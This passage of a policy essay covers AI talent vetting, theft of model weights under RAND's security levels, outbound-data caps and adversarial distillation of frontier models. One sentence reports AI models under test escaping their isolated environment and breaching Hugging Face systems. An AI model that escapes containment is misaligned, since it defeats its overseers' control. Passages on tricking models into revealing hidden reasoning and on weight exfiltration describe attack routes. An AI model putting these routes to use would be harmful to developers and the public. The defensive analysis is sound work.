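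The US government never charged Qian with spying. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, calls the accusation false and quotes former Secretary of the Navy Dan Kimball's description of the deportation as "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The surveillance of Qian may also have had gaps. Brazil describes a classified document that Qian apparently smuggled past US customs and that is on display in a Shanghai library named after him.

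### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

The Dutch authorities made the opposite mistake with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. His clearance covered only limited work, but in 1974 his managers sent him to Urenco's plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate secret German centrifuge designs.

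By 1975 Dutch officials suspected Khan, and in October his employer, FDO, moved him to less sensitive work. The move ended his access but also warned him. In December he left for Pakistan with copied designs and a list of companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go free so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

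Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs alone would not have been enough, because his team spent years getting the machines to run reliably and bought many components in Europe from suppliers he already knew. Governments could still have slowed the project by tightening controls on parts sooner, although supervising Khan more closely in 1974 would have taken far less effort.

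Historians remember Slater, Qian and Khan because the attempts to control them failed. They seldom write about people whom the artisan ban kept at home or a security check kept away from secret work, so the three cases are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The most widely used figures on AI talent come from MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) counts people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It counts the country of their first degree as their country of origin.

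| Share of top AI researchers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% |
| First degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Current workplace, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Current workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% |

Rehman gives nearly the same numbers, about 50 per cent for Chinese universities and 18 per cent for American ones. The United States still employed the largest share in 2022, but its lead had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years. NeurIPS papers are an imperfect measure because the leading companies now publish less of their best work.

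The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The chart in its *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows that net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Both measures point to a steep decline, but net flow is still positive, meaning that more researchers arrive in the United States than leave. The figures are 12-month averages, apparently of monthly counts, which would make the 2025 gain about 310 people. The index counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the country. Net flow can fall because more researchers leave or because fewer arrive. The data cover only talent outside China, so they are a poor guide to how many people are going back there.

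Returns to China are harder to count. Rehman describes a "reverse brain drain" but gives no figure for it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had moved to China.

China's AI progress depends less on returning researchers than people often assume. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

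### Visas and security checks

Governments have their most direct power over people at the border. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up a committee to screen Soviet scientists who wanted to attend American conferences. It refused or delayed visas for meetings on subjects including robotics and cryptography, according to Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*. The presidents of four leading universities objected to related limits on research into integrated circuits, arguing that the government could contain such discoveries only by classifying the whole programme, which would defeat the programme's purpose.

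A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Refusing someone a visa keeps them from learning American methods but also from working on American models, and a Chinese researcher turned away is likely to work for a Chinese employer instead. The fee is an especially poor security measure because it applies whether or not someone is likely to be a spy.

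Security checks are more selective. Rehman wants every Chinese-born or Russian-born AI scientist who stays in the United States to pass a severe naturalisation and clearance process, though he warns against racial profiling. Companies have less freedom than governments to impose such checks because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle government claims that its export-control checks had unlawfully burdened immigrant workers.

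Screening at hiring also cannot detect pressure that begins later. Lohn notes that China has used coercion as well as money to bring researchers back, and cites Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force Chinese people abroad to return. Rehman proposes letting the families of a few especially valuable scientists move to the United States, where Chinese officials would find it harder to threaten them.

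### The deemed export rule and recruitment bans

The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would require one. US citizens, green-card holders and recognised refugees are exempt, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas.

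Most general knowledge about training language models has needed no licence under the deemed export rule, but the government can extend the rule suddenly. A June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's most advanced models also covered foreign nationals living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The rule is hard to enforce when people share knowledge in conversation, and it doesn't cover an engineer who gets a green card, even if they later move abroad. Taking controlled technology to China would then be an ordinary export and might be illegal, but American prosecutors would have trouble bringing a case against someone who stayed there.

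The United States already restricts some of the work Americans can do in China. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips there. The rule led foreign suppliers to withdraw American staff from Chinese factories, and it forced other Americans to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who heads the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, has since changed his citizenship from American to Chinese, according to the company's annual report.

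Rehman favours a wider ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies. It might stop a few senior people whose experience would be hard to replace. It would not cover Chinese citizens working in American laboratories, who are more likely to move to a Chinese company, or affect most of DeepSeek's authors, who never left China.

### Pay and Chinese policy

Employers can also make people want to stay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employers anywhere can match that, but bidding wars mostly move researchers between American companies. Money also isn't everyone's main concern. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic in 2025 for Google DeepMind, an American-owned rival, wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision.

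China recruits through programmes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, which offers research money and high pay. According to Brazil, the Communist Party's Organization Department approves every recruit, and some keep their foreign jobs while hiding the nature of their Chinese work. One participant was Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. A US court convicted him in 2021 of lying about his involvement and of tax offences, and in 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

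*Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) examines the programme's branch for younger scientists. The very best candidates tended to stay abroad. The scientists who returned to China later published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

China also restricts departures. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States because they feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities. The following month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits are easier to impose in China than in a country whose courts protect the right to leave. They may prevent some defections and careless conversations,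 but, as with Britain's artisans, they also give researchers already abroad a reason not to go home.

### Whether vetting is worth its cost

The case for vetting is that one person can do enormous damage, as Khan did. Rehman and Lohn both still want the United States to attract more foreign researchers, because it has usually gained more from them than it has lost. Refugees from Europe were central to the Manhattan Project, and many of the people building American AI models today grew up abroad.

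If the United States had excluded all 100 Chinese researchers in the Carnegie figures, it would have prevented 10 moves to China and lost the work of the 87 who stayed. By this rough comparison, exclusion would have helped the United States only if the harm from the average returnee were at least 8.7 times the benefit from the average researcher who stayed. The true threshold is higher, because Chinese companies could have hired many of the 87 excluded researchers who would otherwise have stayed. Nothing suggests that the average returnee does nearly that much harm, since most returnees probably take ordinary skills rather than a developer's best secrets.

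Averages hide rare disasters, but excluding people by nationality to prevent one does a lot of harm. Suspicion can also drive researchers to leave and take their knowledge with them, which is the loss it is meant to prevent. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to focus heavily on academics with Chinese ties. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent afterwards, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Other causes, including the pandemic and better jobs in China, may explain part of the increase.

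Vetting makes more sense when it is based on access. If a developer shares its most valuable methods with only 50 people, it can check those 50 closely, whatever their nationality, without vetting its other researchers. This would also cover citizens such as Ted Hall, the New York-born Los Alamos spy, whom a check based on nationality would miss.

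## Theft of model weights

Model weights are the most valuable single thing a thief can take from an AI developer for immediate use, because they are a finished product. They are also easier to guard than ideas, because they are a single file too large to memorise, few people need to copy it, and the developer should know where the legitimate copies are.

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study that drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

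### One large file

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous tasks, and the developer can neither see how the model is used nor cut off access.

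Hardly anyone at an AI company needs direct access to the weight files. Customers and most researchers can use the model through software that returns results without letting them copy the weights.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so one badly guarded copy defeats the protection around all the others. A popular model runs in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies, and each needs a copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers also sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

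### Attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone's login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks, physical access, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Twelve of the 38 involve physical access or people, so a developer with flawless software could still lose its weights.

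The experts scored how feasible each attack on an average technology company would be for five grades of attacker. They judged eight of the attacks out of reach for amateurs, criminals and industrial spies but feasible for states. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered these attacks.

The study also introduced the five security levels. For weights, they look like this:

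| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive access, decoy files |
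| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, extremely trusted suppliers only |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 75 per cent of attempts, four would stop 94 per cent and eight would stop 99.6 per cent. Those figures hold only if the layers are independent, and a bribed administrator or a compromised supplier might defeat several at once.

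The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

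### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

The size of the file gives defenders an unusual advantage. If the developer caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, then

time to remove the file = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

For a model of 4 terabytes, the cap makes an enormous difference:

| Outbound limit | Time to remove 4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 67 minutes |
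| 1 megabyte per second | 46 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | Nearly 13 years |

A cap on outbound data can help security systems detect and block a theft, because the theft would show up as unusual traffic. Anthropic gave this as the main purpose of the early limits it introduced in May 2025. This works only if somebody notices in time. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads, and an intruder who went unnoticed for that long could remove 4 terabytes at only 80 kilobytes per second. A stricter design builds the cap into hardware and sets it so low that the theft would take too long even if nobody noticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, adopts the hardware cap.

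Output limits are difficult to apply to a model that has to send answers to customers. Suppose a service sends out 10 million tokens (word fragments of about four bytes each) every second. At that rate, 40 megabytes per second, 4 terabytes would leave in 28 hours. A cap loose enough for the customers would therefore be too loose to stop a thief, but a model used only for internal research could operate under a much tighter one. This may partly explain the heated disagreement among RAND's experts. Some called output limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

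Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to shrink the legitimate traffic. The secure area could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and release only the final answer. Or the strongest model could write a short plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the secure area could carry it out.

The developer also has to base the calculation on the combined limit for all sites that hold the weights. If ten sites each hold a copy and each may send 1 megabyte per second, the combined limit is 10 megabytes per second, and the time needed to send out the weights falls from 46 days to less than five. The calculation should also use the size of the smallest version worth stealing, since developers can often store a model in a quarter of the space with a modest loss of quality.

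Even a well-chosen cap on outbound data does not stop someone from walking out with the weights on a storage drive, and a training secret a few sentences long will fit under any cap. An intruder can still tamper with the model or use it on the developer's own servers. A rival can also train a model on the answers that the cap lets through, which is the basis of distillation.

### Leaks and thefts so far

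No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed frontier model. A hacker read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 but is not believed to have reached even the company's training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

The two best-known losses were leaks by people who had been given the files. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan, and they spread too widely to be recalled. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a Mistral model online. These cases are good evidence that a restricted release to many outsiders is hard to keep restricted, but they provide little evidence about how well a developer can protect weights it never shares.

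The lack of a confirmed intrusion is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most serious state operations they know of. A developer that did find a theft might also keep quiet. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report weight theft only if it results in death or injury. A policy proposal published in June (Anthropic 2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This seems a clear improvement, since the harm may come long after the theft, and by then nobody may be able to trace it.

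Attackers may also be AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

### What a thief could do with the file

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 50 of them could barely hold a 4-terabyte model. A working system would need somewhat more chips, worth a few million dollars in total. A criminal group could rent them, and a state could easily obtain them even under strict chip controls.

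Fifty or a hundred chips can serve only a limited number of users at once. That may be enough for a team of hackers looking for software flaws or a group seeking help with a biological weapon, but it is far from enough to offer the model to a country's businesses or run thousands of automated researchers. Chip controls therefore limit a stolen model's economic and scientific value much more than its value for a narrow attack.

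A thief with spare compute could use the stolen model to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that Chinese developers could get around American chip controls this way. This is somewhat overstated, because smaller models usually lose some of the original's ability and still need chips to serve large numbers of people. But a thief with the weights can generate as much training material as the available hardware allows, with no developer watching for suspicious accounts.

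### The shelf life of stolen weights

The advantage from a stolen model shrinks as newer models catch up. Suppose a rival's best model is 8 months behind the leader's and the two progress at the same speed. If the rival steals the leader's newest model on the day it is finished, the rival's own work will reach the same level 8 months later, and the stolen copy will no longer give it an advantage. If a limit on outbound data makes the theft take 46 days, about six and a half months of advantage remain. With a limit below about 190 kilobytes per second, transferring 4 terabytes out would take more than 8 months, and the rival's own work would catch up before the transfer finished.

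The LLaMA leak lost its importance even faster. In July 2023, about four months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, a better successor that almost anyone could download.

Several things can keep stolen weights useful for longer. Stealing a model before its release would add the months the developer would have held it back. The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the most important targets for this reason, and because some of them help to develop the next generation. If a stolen model speeds up the thief's own research, its effect continues after the model is obsolete, though the thief would need a lot of compute to benefit much. An intruder who keeps their access can also take each new model as it appears, just as a spy can keep taking new methods.

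A stolen model that can help design a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years, even if better models have come out. The extra harm from the theft shrinks, however, because similar abilities will probably have spread through openly published models by then. For a terrorist group that trains no models of its own, the stolen model stops being an advantage only when the group can download one that is equally capable and no more likely to refuse to help.

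### Where developers stand in 2026

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, and it is now 18 months old.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed them primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, and it differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 most in its treatment of insiders, whom SL3 covers. On 14 May 2025, shortly before adopting ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the threats the standard covers, although these are the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

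Anthropic aims to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027, according to the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It also thinks that its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models most worth stealing may arrive months before the hardening is due.

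Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for every developer whose models reach that point, but the company will not commit to it alone. Under its stricter first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

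Other companies had promised less when Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, reviewed their policies in 2025. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have tightened their policies since, and a company's actual security can be better or worse than its promises.

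### Designs for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading developers, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level all the time.

In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, smaller areas called weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and run only software the developer has approved in advance. Each enclave occupies a single building. Data that exceeds the limit on outbound transfers has to travel on an encrypted drive, so guards and couriers become as important as the network.

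The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips, because no company can add them in an emergency. It leaves some hard problems open. Today's AI chips can encrypt much of their work, but commercial designs do not protect against an attacker who has physical access to the chip. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks. The draft does not yet include specific defences against an AI model that tries to copy itself out, although many of those against spies would help.

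Anthropic has tried some of these ideas. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, and it said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. According to the company's update, preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), most of the effort went into testing how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and physical security received much less attention. The update gives no figure for the lost productivity, though other developers would find one useful.

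### What the higher levels cost

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice that any large technology company should follow anyway. Costs rise steeply from SL3 onwards. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest developers already spend that much on data centres, so the extra cost may depend largely on whether they plan for security before they build.

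The draft SL5 standard would affect staff every day. Nobody could bring a phone or any other wireless device into a secure area. Anyone entering without an escort would need the highest of five internal clearance grades, which involves interviews with them and their referees, and would have to work in pairs. Thiergart doubts that the usual government methods would suit AI companies, because official clearances take too long, many of the most important engineers are not US citizens, and few of them would agree to move to a remote desert site.

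The greatest drawback may be slower research. Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The single-building rule might make this impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and exchange drives once a day. They also list as an open question whether a model can answer outside requests at all under SL5. A developer that could not sell access to its best model would lose much of its reason to build it.

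These costs make SL5 a poor choice for most models. A developer could reserve SL5 for the one or two models whose theft would do the most damage and sell access to weaker ones from ordinary data centres. This would be harder if competition forced the developer to sell its strongest model as soon as it was ready.

### Whether a company can hold out against a state

The case for pessimism about securing model weights is strong. The US National Security Agency and the CIA have both lost their own hacking tools, even though protecting secrets is a large part of their work. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. States can also reuse tools and access they have built up over decades, so one more target may cost them far less than the $1 billion that RAND uses to describe a top-priority operation.

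But a state can mount only a few such operations at a time. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. To steal from a developer that has reached SL4, a state would have to use one of its top-priority operations and risk exposing some of its best tools. A state with enough chips and engineers might find it easier to build its own model than to steal one as cheap to train as GPT-4, but it would have far more reason to steal a model that could automate AI research.

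Delaying a theft is also more valuable for weights than for most secrets, because a stolen model may be useful for less than a year. A defence that holds a state off for eight months can therefore remove most of the benefit of stealing it. That is a good reason to pay for SL3 now and to work towards SL4. The case for SL5 depends on how likely developers are to soon build a model whose theft would be disastrous. Buildings and chips take years to design, so a developer that starts only when such a model appears will not be able to protect it to SL5.

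Government help would be most useful where companies can't buy what they need. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular company or employee. It can also test defences with methods that no private firm has. Nevo proposes that US agencies carry out trial attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using the kinds of tools a foreign state would use. Government could also share its methods for making hardware tamper-resistant, and new laws could allow deeper background checks than employers may carry out today. Companies are less short of money, although small, publicly funded pilot facilities could solve problems that every developer faces.

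Government can also change developers' incentives to protect their weights. A developer that loses its weights bears only part of the resulting harm, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind a competitor that does not. Anthropic, for example, has refused to adopt SL4 alone. Requiring the same security of all American companies would remove that disadvantage among them, though it would not bind developers abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, then making the rules stricter as models become more capable. Reporting would cost companies little and would show more reliably than outsiders' guesses which security level each has reached.

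The more a government does to protect model weights, the more access it will probably want in return. The US government would own Nevo's full-scale data centres, and companies would help run them. Foreign states would find it much harder to steal the weights, but the US government could also take control of them much more easily.

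## Distillation through access to a model

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It can narrow a developer's lead even if the developer guards its weights perfectly, because a distiller needs only an account to query the model.

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which American companies and officials call "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack".

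### From matching probabilities to copying answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google popularised distillation in 2015 as a way to compress a large neural network into a smaller one that takes less computing power to run. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, an ordinary training label only identifies an image as a 2. A large trained network might give 2 a probability of 99.9 per cent, and still rate 7 as far more likely than 4. A smaller "student" network trained on these probabilities also learns which digits look alike.

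They are often too close to zero to influence training much, so Hinton and his colleagues softened them with a setting called the temperature, T. If the network gives option i a score of zᵢ, then

probability of i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the options. With three options that score 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. A temperature of 5 gives 52.2, 28.6 and 19.2 per cent, which makes the ranking of the wrong answers much easier to learn.

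In one experiment, a small network trained in the usual way misread 146 of 10,000 test digits. A network of the same size trained to match a larger one misread 74, while the larger one misread 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network to match the larger one. The small network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that digit.

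API customers usually receive text instead of a full set of probabilities, so today's distillers train the student to reproduce the teacher's written answers. A single answer carries much less information than the probabilities behind it, so distillers collect many answers, though a modest aim requires fewer. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 to train a small Meta model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did.

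### Four uses of a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one.

The most familiar method of distillation is to generate training data with the teacher model. The developer picks a skill, such as fixing faulty software, and collects thousands of varied tasks that require it. The teacher can also write these tasks. The developer then sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers (for software, found by running tests) and trains the student model to reproduce the rest.

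Collecting reasoning traces works the same way but targets the steps a model writes out before it answers. A trace can include false starts and checks, so a student model trained on it can learn how to approach a problem as well as what the answer is. Many American developers hide these traces, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing them or ask it to write an explanation for a finished answer. That explanation may not match how the model reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

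A teacher model can also clean data from other sources by marking duplicates, errors and subtle flaws in arguments. The student then trains on text the teacher never wrote, so this use of the teacher would be very hard to detect in the finished model.

In reinforcement learning, the student tries each problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it should after a rewrite in another programming language. A distiller can use the teacher as the grader, or collect the teacher's grades and train a separate grader on them. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it could in principle become better than the teacher at the skill being graded.

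### What distillation cannot do

Distillation transfers only the skills that the distiller's questions draw out, and it does not reproduce the teacher's weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much compute it has for training. More outputs do not always help. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that they can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned.

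The student also has to be a strong model already. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. The highest estimate of what three Chinese companies together took from Anthropic's Claude models is 400 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of that. Distillation therefore improves the later stages of training, but the developer still has to do the pretraining, which uses the most compute. Distillation does save the developer some compute, because the teacher's owner runs the chips that produce the answers.

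A distiller also has to wait until it can query the teacher model. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating, outsiders cannot distil it.

### What the companies found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

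Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. According to CNAS, even a third of the exchanged tokens would exceed that amount "by orders of magnitude".

This overstates the case. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, or roughly one order of magnitude more. The actual split was also far from equal. The table divides Lambert's estimate in proportion to Anthropic's count of exchanges for each company, assuming all exchanges were equally long.

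| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.4 to 3.6 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | 31 to 82 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 118 to 314 billion | 18 to 49 |

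DeepSeek took less data from Claude than its own model's fine-tuning set contained, while MiniMax took far more than that set. Volume is only a rough guide to value, because a grade from Claude can be very useful to the student model but take only a few tokens. The counts also cover only the campaigns that one developer noticed.

The data was cheap, since 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million at the $15 per million that Anthropic charged in 2025 for output from its mid-range models.

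Google and OpenAI also reported campaigns in February. Google described one that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning, or 1 to 2.5 billion tokens by Lambert's method, but did not name the company responsible. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had sent their requests through other companies' routing services to disguise the source.

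OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a later campaign that began in early July and targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the model into repeating its reasoning where they could read it. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or access its databases.

### The US government's accusations

The White House made its own accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to make models expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails. In the memorandum,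 the White House promised to share information with American companies and hold the distillers accountable.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data.

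Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but some of the dates would still be wrong. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for what went into a particular model, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

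American officials also disagree with people familiar with Chinese developers about whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress or one of several.

### Chinese documents

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data.

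In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

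Scientists who publish their methods under their own names probably don't think they are stealing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive for economic reasons, since a team can pay once for a hard answer and train on it repeatedly. According to AsiaOne, government documents promote distillation as a way to bring cheap AI to Chinese factories, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

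### Resellers and what each company can see

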